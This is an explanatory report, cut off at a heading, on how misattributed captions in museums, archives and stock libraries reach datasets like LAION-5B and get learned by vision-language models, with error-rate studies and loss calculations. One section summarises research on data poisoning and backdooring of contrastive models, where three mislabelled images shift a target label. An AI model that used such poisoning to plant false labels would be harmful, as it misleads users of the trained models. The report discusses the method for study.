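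The estimate that 1.4 per cent of captions were wrong may be too low. The commission checked the photographs that critics had disputed, so it could have missed errors that no critic had spotted. Also, 735 of the 1,433 photographs were small portraits, filling two panels, of the victims of one mass shooting in Serbia. If none of the disputed photographs was among those portraits, the rate for the other 698 was up to 2.7 per cent.

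The count also seems to cover only photographs of crimes committed by someone other than the Wehrmacht. It might leave out photographs of Wehrmacht crimes captioned with the wrong town or date, although forum.lu (2015) reports that the commission complained of factual errors, inaccuracies and carelessness in the exhibition.

Critics' counts can also be wrong. Krisztián Ungváry, one of the historians who attacked the exhibition, argued that a photograph of three men on a gallows showed German deserters. He relied on a version in a 1964 picture book, where a sign around one man's neck reads "I am a coward", and accused the exhibitors of removing the words. Arani compared the book's version with earlier prints, including one that a Polish photo-lab worker had kept since the war, and concluded that someone had painted the words on. The evidence pointed to an execution in occupied Poland. The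 exhibition's vague caption, "Unknown place, USSR or Poland", was correct, but an auditor who accepted every complaint would have counted it as an error.

The review also gives no error rate for the archives that supplied the photographs. The commission found that the exhibitors had introduced some bad captions by changing the archives' wording, and had copied others from the archives without checking them.

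The Library of Congress collected corrections from the public on a larger scale. In January 2008 it began posting historical photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and asked people to add tags and comments. *For the Common Good* (Springer, Dulabahn and colleagues, 2008) reports that by October the library had posted 4,615 photographs and had used information from Flickr users to improve more than 500 catalogue records.

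Library of Congress' *Tradition Meets Web 2.0* describes the 500 records as changed or expanded with information that was new "or in some cases corrected", and gives no number for the corrections. Most of the changes may not have been corrections, so dividing 500 by 4,615 does not show that 11 per cent of the captions were wrong. For example, one photograph had the short but correct caption "Reid Funeral", and the library added that it showed the crowd outside a New York cathedral at the funeral of Whitelaw Reid, the American ambassador to Britain.

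The true number of errors could also be higher than the number of corrections. Users left no comment on 1,742 of the photographs and may never have checked those captions. Staff verified information before adding it to the catalogue, and in 2009 they still had hundreds of records to update. Many commenters supported their information with links to old newspaper articles, so they were probably better at noticing when a caption named the wrong funeral than when it misidentified a face in a crowd.

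The library had also chosen these photographs partly because many had arrived with sparse captions that the public could help improve, so they are a poor sample of its collection.

### Data entry and paintings

Two studies of student work show how much the error rate depends on which field the auditor checks. In *Error Rates*, a report on a university museum's database, Craig examined 791 records that one undergraduate made over about six weeks in 2021. The object name, which should come from a standard vocabulary, was wrong in 66.25 per cent of them. Craig thought the true figure was almost certainly higher, because many records lacked a description or photograph good enough to verify the name.

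Craig also had to edit the descriptions in 92.04 per cent of the records. The edits mostly dealt with spelling, capital letters and incomplete sentences, so the figure is a poor measure of how many captions were false. The sample was also the work of one student, whose error rate for object names was higher than that of several colleagues.

*Exploring Accuracy, Completeness, and Consistency of Student-Created VRA Core 4.0 Paintings Metadata*, by Zavalin and Zavalina, is a 2024 study of painting records that graduate students on an introductory course created using VRA Core, a cataloguing standard for artworks. Every record had at least one mistake, and the average was about seven. The artist's name field was inaccurate in 9.38 per cent of records, and the field for the painting's subject was inaccurate in 53.13 per cent.

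The percentages are all multiples of about 3.13, which suggests that there were 32 records and that three had an inaccurate artist's name. Even if the 32 were a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the error rate would run from about 3 to 24 per cent. "Inaccurate" also included typing errors and wrongly formatted codes, so all three records may have named the right painter. In the subject field, students often entered the artist's name or the painting's style, which may be correct but doesn't describe what the painting depicts.

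Zavalin and Zavalina write that no published study had evaluated professional cataloguers' metadata for artworks. If so, nobody had measured how often museum records of paintings name the wrong artist, which is the rate that matters most for a case like Wautier's. Anyone measuring it would have to check the records against current expert opinion and decide whether "attributed to Ghislandi" is wrong when most specialists prefer Ceruti.

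The complaints about scale insects on Adobe Stock and fungi on Alamy can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the people who complained did not count the correctly named pictures. A buyer or stock library could estimate the rate with the method above, by drawing 300 insect pictures at random and paying an entomologist to check the names.

The table separates the rates by what the checkers counted as an error.

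| Type of collection | Type of error | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbarium specimens, African gingers | Wrong species, outdated name, or no species name | At least 58% of about 4,500 | Goodwin and colleagues |
| Herbarium duplicates, dipterocarp trees | Different names for parts of the same plant | 29.1% of 9,222 collections | Goodwin and colleagues |
| Museum birds | Wrong species | 4.7% of 465 | Mikula and colleagues |
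| Museum birds | No species name | 15.7% of 465 | Mikula and colleagues |
| Museum birds | Outdated name | 17% of 465 | Mikula and colleagues |
| Web pictures of wild animals | Animal does not belong to the labelled class | 12.3% of 13,450 | Luccioni and Rolnick |
| Exhibition of war photographs | Incorrect label, among disputed pictures | Under 1.4% of 1,433 | hdgö |
| Library photographs on Flickr | Additions and corrections together | No error rate | Springer and colleagues |
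| University museum objects, one student's records | Wrong term for the object | 66.25% of 791 | *Error Rates* |
| University museum objects, one student's records | Description needed editing | 92.04% of 791 | *Error Rates* |
| Paintings, students' records | Inaccurate artist's name field, including typing errors | 9.38% of about 32 | Zavalin and Zavalina |
| Stock photographs | Wrong species, from users' complaints | No error rate | Adobe and Alamy forums |

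## How archive captions reach training sets

Suppose a museum publishes a portrait online under the wrong painter's name. A print shop sells it as a poster, someone saves the poster to Pinterest, and a blogger uses it to illustrate a post. Each might copy the museum's caption or write a new one based on it. A program that collects pictures from the web could then find four captions that agree on the painter, although they all come from the museum's mistake.

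The best-documented collection of this kind is LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that LAION, a German non-profit, released in 2022.

### From a web page to LAION-5B

LAION's developers started from Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied web pages since 2008. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and a recent one covered around 3 billion pages. The developers' program searched the code of Common Crawl's pages for image tags with alt text (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). Fewer than 40 per cent of web images have any alt text, according to *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's investigation of the dataset.

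The program collected the alt text but not the visible caption. If a museum had put "attributed to" only in the caption, the qualifier was lost at this step.

Next, the program sorted the alt text into English, other languages, and text whose language it could not detect, often product or place names. It downloaded each picture and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Finally, CLIP, a contrastively trained model from OpenAI, scored how well the text and image in each remaining pair matched. The developers removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which eliminated around 90 per cent of some 50 billion candidates.

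"Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" is long enough to pass the length rule, and no step compared names with a catalogue record. Buschek and Thorp found that the highest alignment scores mostly went to pictures containing words that matched the alt text, and the 1905 photograph of Wautier's self-portrait has "Artemisia" on a column. If the letters were legible in a web copy, the picture could well have scored higher with Gentileschi's name than with Wautier's.

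LAION released a list of pairs without the pictures. Each entry has the picture's web address and dimensions, the text, the alignment score, and estimates of whether the picture has a watermark or is unsafe. It does not include the address of the page where the program found the picture, so a developer who doubts a caption can't simply read the text around it.

LAION withdrew this set in December 2023, after researchers at Stanford identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. CommonPool, another large set with 12.8 billion pairs, also takes its pictures and alt text from Common Crawl and uses CLIP to score them.

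### Which websites the pictures came from

Buschek and Thorp counted nearly 155 million image-text pairs from Pinterest in LAION-5B, about one in forty. Another 140 million came from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations.

These sites host many pictures and have unusually good reasons to supply alt text. Pinterest generates the captions on its pages from alt text, so its users learned to write it before saving a picture. Shopify's sellers write it to rank higher in search results. SlidePlayer seems to fill it in automatically with words from the slides. None of this encourages accurate attribution. A poster seller has a reason to use the most famous name available, and the words on an art history slide may refer to a different painting from the one pictured.

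A smaller sample gives a better view of art sites and stock libraries. In Willison (2022), in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion*, the programmer Simon Willison describes building a search engine with Andy Baio for 12,096,835 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics. This is a part of LAION-5B that a program selected for visual appeal, and Stability AI used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Baio and Willison counted the pictures by the website that hosted them:

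| Host | Pictures in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 1,044,000 | 8.6% |
| Fine Art America, a shop for prints and posters | 698,000 | 5.8% |
| 123RF, a stock library | 497,000 | 4.1% |
| Adobe Stock | 171,000 | 1.4% |
| Flickr | 121,000 | 1.0% |
| Wikimedia | 74,000 | 0.6% |
| Getty Images | 15,000 | 0.1% |

The sample contains only the pictures that the program rated 6 or higher for appearance, so its proportions differ from those of LAION-5B as a whole. Pinterest's share, for example, is more than three times as large.

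The table also understates how many pictures began in an archive or stock library, because it counts each picture only under its last host. A museum's painting counts as Fine Art America's if the shop sells a print of it, and a Getty Images photograph on a newspaper's website counts as the newspaper's. Baio and Willison saw the same problem with ArtStation, a site where artists show their work. They found 6,292 pictures on ArtStation's domain and another 2,740 on other sites with "artstation" in the caption. If all of these came from ArtStation, counting by domain missed 30 per cent of them. Print shops have little reason to name the museum in the alt text, so a similar search would find fewer of a museum's pictures, and the share of LAION-5B that began in archives is unknown.

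Selecting images for their appearance also affects which archive captions reach a model. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the scoring program behind LAION-Aesthetics on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 3,284, or 1.3 per cent, scored 6 or higher. The share was 21 per cent for European paintings, but only 7 of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached that score. A training set with this cut-off would include some of the museum's attributions of paintings but almost none of its labels for Greek and Roman objects.

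### Direct routes from museums and stock agencies

Developers can also get pictures directly from the institutions that hold them. The Metropolitan Museum lets anyone download its public-domain images with information about the artist, culture and medium. Taylor and colleagues used these images to test a program, but a developer could also train a model on them. A direct download avoids the copying errors of print shops and blogs, and it can preserve a qualifier if the developer takes the right fields. But it also includes any mistakes in the museum's records.

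Public Domain 12M (PD12M) was the largest public-domain image set when it came out. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) report in *Public Domain 12M* that their company, Spawning, gathered 23.1 million images from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, and from websites that combine such collections. They added 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where the public posts wildlife pictures. They accepted only images that the source had labelled as public domain or CC0, a licence that waives the owner's rights.

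They then reduced the roughly 38 million images to 12.4 million by removing document scans, duplicates, very small images and the half that scored lowest for appearance. When they found several copies of an image, they preferred the one from a museum or similar institution. The opposite tends to happen in a web crawl, where a museum's page is one copy among many.

Spawning collected the museums' captions but left them out of the first release of PD12M, partly because some institutions put an image in the public domain while placing a more restrictive licence on its catalogue record. A model generated new captions from the images alone. Spawning intends to add more of the source information in later versions and expects that giving it to a captioning model would make the captions more specific. The model would then also receive any wrong names in the records.

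Stock agencies sell licences to AI companies. In July 2023, for example, Shutterstock announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with images, video and music for training, together with their metadata. Such a licence permits the use of captions but leaves them as the contributing photographers wrote them, including any errors, such as the wrong species name.

It has become harder to tell which of these routes a new model depends on. Taylor and colleagues report that developers of image generators have grown cautious about disclosing their training data. Stability AI named the LAION sets it used for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 version it mentioned only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data.

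### Which sets keep the names

A false attribution can reach a model only if the training set still contains the name, and some developers remove names on purpose. The most thorough example is *Conceptual Captions*, a set of 3.3 million image-caption pairs that Google made from alt text (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018). Google's program discarded 99.8 per cent of the candidate pairs. In the remaining captions, it replaced names with general words and deleted dates and many locations. For example, alt text that named Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville, France, in September 2003 became "actors attend the premiere at festival."

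The same treatment would turn "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" into something like "self-portrait by artist". A model trained only on Conceptual Captions therefore cannot learn who painted a picture, whether the original caption was right or wrong, unless the software missed the name.

Sharma and colleagues removed the names because they thought a captioning model would find them extremely hard to learn. To illustrate the problem, they trained a model on alt text that still included names and showed it a photograph of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney. It produced a caption about Justin Bieber at the Billboard Music Awards. The photograph's alt text correctly named Barnes, so a model can give a wrong name even when the picture's original caption is right.

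Google researchers later made a larger set, CC12M, with looser rules. According to *Conceptual 12M* (2021), they replaced people's names with a placeholder to protect privacy, which changed about a quarter of the captions, but otherwise kept the text as raw as possible. Place names could therefore remain, and "Zanzibar" appears 1,138 times in CC12M but never in Conceptual Captions. A model trained on CC12M could learn the wrong town for a photograph, but should not be able to learn the wrong artist for a painting.

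Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, collected 1.8 billion pairs of images and alt text for ALIGN, a contrastively trained model from Google, and left names in the text. They dropped alt text shared by more than ten images, because it was often irrelevant, like "1920x1080". They also dropped alt text that had fewer than three words or more than twenty, or that contained very rare words or word pairs.

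These rules keep or remove attributions regardless of their accuracy. "Artemisia Gentileschi" is too short to pass, but "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" is long enough. If eleven websites copied that longer caption word for word and the program counted their copies as separate images, it would remove the caption, but it could keep all eleven versions if each website changed the wording slightly. The rule about rare words could also remove a little-known painter's name while keeping a famous one, but the list of permitted words and word pairs had 100 million entries, so this probably affected only very obscure names.

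| Set | Pairs | Source of the captions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | Alt text | Replaced with general words or deleted |
| CC12M | 12.4 million | Alt text | People's names replaced, other names kept |
| ALIGN's training set | 1.8 billion | Alt text | Kept, apart from rare ones |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion | Alt text | Kept |
| PD12M | 12.4 million | A captioning model | Names from the source records left out |

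PD12M's captions can still contain some artists' names, because the captioning model may add them. Spawning removed the names of artists who were alive after 1954, to avoid linking them to old works in a similar style, but a caption can still name earlier artists such as Rubens and Gentileschi.

### What the published noise rates measure

Papers about training on web captions often report that between 3 and 20 per cent of the pairs in Conceptual Captions are wrong. Huang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching*, give this range and cite only Sharma and colleagues for it. But Sharma and colleagues did not report a range of error rates. They asked professional raters to label 4,000 pairs "good" or "bad", with three raters for each pair, and reported how many pairs got at least one, two or three "good" ratings:

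| Ratings of "good" | Share of pairs | Share that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| At least two of three | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| All three | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The 3 and 20 per cent are probably rounded from the first and last figures in the right-hand column. If so, the range comes from applying a very lenient rule and a very strict one to the same ratings, and does not measure uncertainty in the error rate. By majority vote, the rate was 9.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8.8 to 10.7 per cent.

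Later papers changed the figure's meaning as they repeated it. *Noisy Correspondence Learning with Self-Reinforcing Errors Mitigation* (2023) gives only the strictest count, "approximately 20%", for a sample of the set. *ReCon* (2025) restores the range but applies it to "mismatched or weakly-matched pairs". That description is fairer because one "bad" rating out of three doesn't make a caption false.

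Two annotators scored how well the alt text fitted the picture in 100 examples from CC12M, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave 76.6 per cent of the captions a 4 or a 5. The other 23.4 per cent fitted poorly or only partly, though with so few examples the interval around that figure is wide, at roughly 16 to 33 per cent.

None of these figures measures misattribution. Sharma and colleagues told their raters to use "just common-sense judgment", so the raters could catch a mismatch but not a plausible wrong name. The raters also saw the captions after the program had removed the names, so a caption that originally named the wrong actor would have mentioned only "an actor" and seemed correct.

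The experiments that use these rates have the same limitation. Huang and colleagues added noise to a clean set by randomly shuffling the captions among the pictures, which mostly produces mismatches. The real bad captions that their method detected included "take a look at this ! share some with your friends !"

The error rates for museums and herbaria don't give the rate in LAION-5B either, because websites copy some captions far more than others. If an archive has 95 correct captions and 5 wrong ones, and websites copy each correct caption twice and each wrong one twenty times, a crawl of the copies will find 190 correct captions and 100 wrong ones. The error rate rises from 5 to 34 per cent without anyone making a new mistake. If the wrong captions belong to obscure pictures that nobody copies, the rate falls to zero. Estimating the rate in LAION-5B would require specialists to check a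 random sample of its captions that name a maker, place or species.

### Why corrections arrive late or not at all

When a curator corrects a catalogue record, the museum's web page may change the same day. But if someone typed the image's alt text separately, it may still contain the error, and LAION's program would read only the alt text. The museum also cannot edit the copies of the caption that print shops, Pinterest users and bloggers have made.

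A corrected page can enter the next web crawl, but existing training sets don't change. In 2023, for example, Matthäus published evidence that the photograph known as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa" was taken in Berdychiv. LAION-5B had come out a year earlier, so any captions for the photograph in that set could not have drawn on his finding. CC12M, extracted in May 2020, is older still, but the 2025 survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* lists it among the sets for training image generators.

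LAION-5B's released files contain each caption but only the web address of its picture, which developers download themselves. A museum that corrects a caption on its page therefore doesn't change the caption in the dataset. If the museum puts a different picture at the old address, developers may download the new picture with the old caption. Deleting the picture removes the pair from future downloads, but not from copies developers already have.

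Museums that block crawlers could make the imbalance worse, because their corrected captions won't appear in later crawls, while uncorrected copies on other websites still can. Meyer and colleagues point out that web scraping pushes hosting costs onto the original publishers, often public institutions, and that more websites now restrict crawlers.

PD12M has a better system for making changes. Spawning hosts the images itself and keeps a log of changes for each one. Anyone can flag an image for any reason, which hides it until a reviewer restores it or substitutes a similar one. But somebody still has to notice the problem, and a developer who downloaded an earlier version has to download the new one. If Spawning adds the museums' records as planned, it will need to keep checking them for changes, or the set will keep attributions that the museums have dropped.

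## How a model learns a false attribution

Neither contrastive nor generative training checks whether a caption is true, so a model learns a false name the same way it learns a true one. How well it learns the false name depends on how many copies of the picture are captioned with it, whether other copies are captioned with the true name, and how often each name appears elsewhere in the data.

### The contrastive loss

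A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training changes the model to make that number smaller. For one picture and its caption, the contrastive loss is

loss(x, t) = −log [ exp(s(x, t)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, t′)/τ) ]

Here x is the picture and t is the caption paired with it. The function s gives the similarity between the picture's numbers and a caption's numbers, on a scale from −1 to 1. The sum runs over every caption t′ in the batch, including t. The temperature, τ, is a small positive number that controls how much a difference in similarity matters. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula averaged over all the pairs in a batch.

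The fraction in the brackets is the probability that the model assigns to t as the picture's caption, out of all the captions in the batch. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0.

Suppose a batch pairs the Spencer portrait with the caption "Self-portrait by Artemisia Gentileschi" and also contains captions for a cat, a harbour and a truck. The four captions' similarities to the portrait are 0.30, 0.05, 0.10 and 0, and τ is 0.1. The fraction is 20.1/25.5, or 79 per cent, and the loss is 0.24. If training raises the first similarity to 0.40 and the others stay the same, the fraction rises to 91 per cent and the loss falls to 0.09.

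If Wautier's name replaces Gentileschi's and the starting similarity stays at 0.30, every number stays the same. The formula contains similarities and a temperature but nothing about who painted the picture, so training pulls the false name towards the portrait as strongly as it would pull the true one. In practice the starting similarities may differ, for instance because the model already connects one of the names with pictures of this kind.

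The strength of the pull depends on the other captions in the batch. As s(x, t) rises, the loss falls at a rate of (1 − p)/τ, where p is the fraction in the brackets. In the batch above, the rate is about 2.1. The word "self-portrait" is enough to tell the right caption from the ones about a cat, a harbour and a truck, so training does little to teach the model the painter's name. But if the batch also contains a caption for another woman's self-portrait, with a similarity of 0.28, p drops to 48 per cent and the rate rises to 5.2. The name is now the main difference between the two highest-scoring captions, so training has to use it to separate them.

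The formula also implies that a model learns most from captions it would not have predicted. Wang and colleagues measured something close to this by training pairs of models on photographs of everyday scenes. They left certain image-text pairs out of one model's data and compared how closely each model matched the omitted pictures with their captions. A large difference means that the model trained on an image-text pair memorised it instead of working out the match from similar examples.

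In one experiment, the captions of 500 of the 5,000 tested image-caption pairs were shuffled. The average memorisation score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the rest. The correctly captioned pairs scored almost the same, 0.438, when no captions were shuffled, so the wrong captions did not noticeably affect how the model learned the others.

The experiment shows that a model can learn wrong captions very well through contrastive training, but shuffling mostly produces captions that don't match their images. A misattributed caption could score lower, because a model could match everything except the name without memorising anything.

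### The loss for the next word

Generative training uses a simpler loss, which Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) write as −log p(y | x, q) in *Corrupted but Not Broken*. Here x is the picture, q is the request or the text so far, and y is the response in the training data. For a response of several tokens, the loss is the sum of the losses for the individual tokens.

If a model gives "Artemisia" a probability of 2 per cent after the Spencer portrait and the words "Self-portrait by", the loss for that token is 3.9. Training on the false caption might raise the probability to 50 per cent, which would cut the loss to 0.7. Training on a caption with Wautier's name would do the same for "Michaelina". Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, raising the probability of one first name lowers the others. "Gentileschi" almost always follows "Artemisia", so the first token effectively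 determines which painter the model names.

Researchers had already described this kind of error in text. TruthfulQA, a test published in 2022, contains questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. An inherited error is the same idea applied to captions, although the falsehood may come from one careless editor instead of a popular belief.

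### Three wrong pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how few wrong captions it takes to change how a contrastive model labels one chosen picture. They added images with wrong captions to the roughly 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions and trained 32 models. The models classified the picture into one of 1,000 object categories, so a wrong label chosen in advance would come up by chance about 0.1 per cent of the time. With three wrongly captioned images added, the models gave that label 40 per cent of the time.

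If each of the 32 models supplied one result, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 26 to 58 per cent. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it is still hundreds of times higher than chance. The models' general accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount, so an ordinary test of the whole model would have missed the error.

The result suggests that a false caption on an archive picture doesn't need to be common in the training set for a model to learn it, and that three websites copying it could be enough. But the experiment differed from accidental mislabeling in ways that made the wrong label easier to learn. Carlini and Terzis took the target pictures from a part of Conceptual Captions that they did not use for training, so the training data had no correctly captioned copies to counteract the wrong ones. The models also went through the data 30 times, so they processed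 the three wrong pairs 90 times in all. And the wrong labels named ordinary objects, which the models could learn from many other pictures, whereas a painter's name may be rare.

The experiment most closely resembles the case of an obscure photograph that an archive published once with the wrong name and a few blogs copied. It applies less well to the Spencer portrait, because some copies online now name Wautier.

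### When true and false captions compete

Suppose a training set contains 20 copies of a portrait. Fourteen have captions with the false name, four with the true name, and two with no name. The 18 captions with a name are otherwise identical, so the name always follows the same words.

Suppose a generative model gives probability q to the false name at that point and 1 − q to the true name. The total loss over the 18 captions is −14 log q − 4 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest when q is 14/18, so a model that fits the data as well as possible gives the false name a probability of 78 per cent. The two captions without a name have no effect, because they never reach the point where a name comes next.

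| Change to the 20 copies | False name | True name | No name | Probability of the false name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 4 | 2 | 78% |
| Correct one false caption | 13 | 5 | 2 | 72% |
| Delete one false copy | 13 | 4 | 2 | 76% |
| Add the true name to a caption without one | 14 | 5 | 1 | 74% |
| Correct five false captions | 9 | 9 | 2 | 50% |

If only the museum corrects its page, the false name's probability falls from about 78 to 72 per cent. Assistants usually answer with a name and not a probability, so they may state the false name just as flatly at 72 per cent as at 78. Five corrections produce a tie, and six put the true name ahead.

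Developers often remove duplicate pictures before training. If they keep one of the 20 copies at random, the surviving caption has a 70 per cent chance of giving the false name, a 20 per cent chance of giving the true one, and a 10 per cent chance of giving neither. Deduplication therefore removes any captions that contradict the surviving one. But if the false name survives, the model sees it with this picture only once per pass through the data, so it may not learn it. Choosing the copy by a rule could work better than choosing at random. For example, PD12M's preference for museum copies would help if the museum had corrected its record.

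Experiments on text support the idea that a model keeps both versions of a contradictory fact. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained language models on short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that differed on one fact, either the person's university or employer. They also trained comparison models on the same people without the contradictory second biographies.

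They then measured how uncertain a model's prediction was at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers, uncertainty fell in the same way with consistent and contradictory biographies until about layer 40. After that, it kept falling towards zero with consistent biographies but rose with contradictory ones, because part of the probability moved to the competing answer. The other three language models showed the same pattern.

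A model that fitted the counts perfectly would give the 78 per cent, but real captions don't all influence a model equally. Pham and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured the version of a fact that appeared in formal, well-spelled text. If pictures and captions work the same way, a museum's neat caption could outweigh several untidy copies, whether or not it is correct. The model may also have seen Wautier's other paintings under her own name. If it has learned what they look like, the Spencer portrait's appearance will raise the probability of her name above what the 20 captions alone would produce.

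The calculation also does not carry over directly to contrastive training. With 3 million pairs and batches of 1,024, two particular copies of a portrait have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being in the same batch on each pass. Training therefore rarely compares the true and false captions directly. Instead, it compares each of them with captions for other pictures, and common captions appear more often and are pushed away more often.

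A contrastive model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore score a name by how much more often it appears with this picture than with pictures in general. In the 20 copies, the false name is 3.5 times as common as the true one. If the false name is ten times as common in the whole training set, the model would rank the true name higher. If the two names are equally common overall, it would rank the false one higher. A famous name thus has a disadvantage in contrastive training that it does not have when a model predicts the next word.

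### Scattered errors and copied errors

Now suppose that the 14 false captions name seven different painters, two captions for each. Each false name then has a probability of 2/18, or 11 per cent, while the true name has 4/18, or 22 per cent. A model that answers with the most probable name will be right, even though most of the captions are wrong. If 14 websites instead copy one mistake, the false name has a probability of 14/18, or 78 per cent, and the model will answer with it.

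When the wrong captions are split among different names, the true name benefits even if the model has no tendency to favour truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether such a tendency also exists. The models in the main experiment had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They learned from 5,000 mathematical problems written in English, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

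In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. A model that only copied the frequencies in the data would give half the probability to the correct solutions in both versions.

Measuring the result is harder than it sounds. A common method is to compare the correct answer with one wrong answer and count how often the correct one has the higher probability. But if a problem has ten possible wrong answers, a model that copies frequencies could give 50 per cent to the correct answer and 5 per cent to each wrong one. The correct answer would then win every comparison, although the model treated correct and incorrect text equally. Krestnikov therefore divided the correct answer's probability by the combined probability of the correct answer and every wrong answer that the error generator could have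 produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A share above 50 per cent would mean that the model favours the correct answer by more than its frequency explains.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against all possible random errors | Share against the one random error in the data | Share against a consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
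| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest of these models gave the correct answer 59 per cent of the probability, a modest advantage. The smaller models showed no advantage, although their figures are probably too low. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on related problems with no false rule, about a third of the probability still went to wrong answers that never occurred in the data.

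With a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any size. Its share was slightly below 50 per cent, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to have a higher probability. When the solutions were the same length, its share ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

The difference was bigger in the models' own answers. On 500 new problems, the largest model was right 52.8 per cent of the time after training with random errors and 35.5 per cent after training with the false rule. Some of that gap may come from splitting, as in the example with seven painters.

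A higher proportion of false copies also made the model more likely to favour the false solution. It gave that solution the higher probability in 72 per cent of comparisons when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of comparisons when 80 per cent did. Random errors had a weaker effect. With four different random errors for each correct solution, the correct one had a share of 36 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would give. The other 64 per cent was split among the errors, so each had at most 16 per cent on average.

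An earlier version of the paper argued that models favour truth because true answers take less information to describe than a collection of unrelated errors. Its main evidence was that the correct answer won 47 per cent of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79 per cent when there were two. But the correct answer's share of the probability hardly changed (47.9 and 47.8 per cent), so the apparent gain came from splitting the remaining probability between two false answers. Krestnikov has withdrawn that argument, along with claims that models favour consistent errors over correct answers and that the advantage for truth appears at every size.

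A later experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggests that the important factor is whether the model can predict the error. When errors were random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5 and 56.8 per cent. When the model could predict which error would appear from one digit in the problem, the share fell to between 43.1 and 44.7 per cent, even though the errors still varied from one problem to the next. Compared with the predictable error alone, the correct answer still had a 65 per cent share in a model with 474 million parameters. A false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem left the correct answer with a small advantage, and this exception remains unexplained.

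Applying these results to captions requires care, because a copied caption differs from a consistent false rule. If archives credited all of Wautier's portraits to her brother Charles, a model could learn the rule "portraits that look like this are by Charles Wautier", and the experiments suggest that nothing in training would remove it.

The single false caption for the Spencer portrait is more like a random error in one problem. In the main experiment, the largest model gave the correct solution 77.6 per cent of the time when it had seen that solution and a single random error equally often, presumably because other problems had taught it how to work out the answer. For a painting, the artist's style might have a similar effect. But the name of an unknown sitter follows no rule that a model could learn from other photographs, so the model could be as likely to give a false name as the true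 one, or more likely if more websites copy the false name.

### False statements added to later training

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) started with language models that had already learned many facts. They chose 52 questions, such as what the capital of France is, and gave each a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Marseille. They then trained the models further on texts that stated one answer or the other in styles such as news articles, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of texts with the wrong answer.

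| Share of texts with the wrong answer | How often the models then gave it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The ranges cover models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The paper's abstract says that a false share of 50 to 100 per cent changed over 55 per cent of the answers, but in the detailed results this happened only at 90 per cent and above.

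Typically, another 25 to 35 per cent of answers matched neither the correct answer nor the false one, and this share changed little as the proportion of false texts rose. The false texts therefore mostly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than making the models less certain. Models tended to keep the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly. When all the texts were false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps.

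Even when every new text was false, the models did not always give the wrong answer, perhaps partly because of what they had learned earlier. A model has usually read many times that Paris is the capital of France, but it may never have read who painted an obscure portrait, so a false caption for that portrait would contradict less of what it had learned. However, the experiment gives only limited support for this idea, because Churina and colleagues found larger shifts for common, concrete facts than for specialised ones.

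The models also gave wrong answers when the researchers reworded the questions. In Russian, which the additional training had not used, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but they gave an unclear answer more often than the false one. A false attribution learned from English captions might similarly be weaker in other languages.

The experiments by Krestnikov and by Churina and colleagues used only text. Their results show how the next-word loss handles contradictory statements, but there was no picture to support or contradict the answer. Their training data also consisted entirely of the facts in question, whereas a false caption in LAION-5B is one of billions of image-text pairs.

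### Wrong captions in vision-language training

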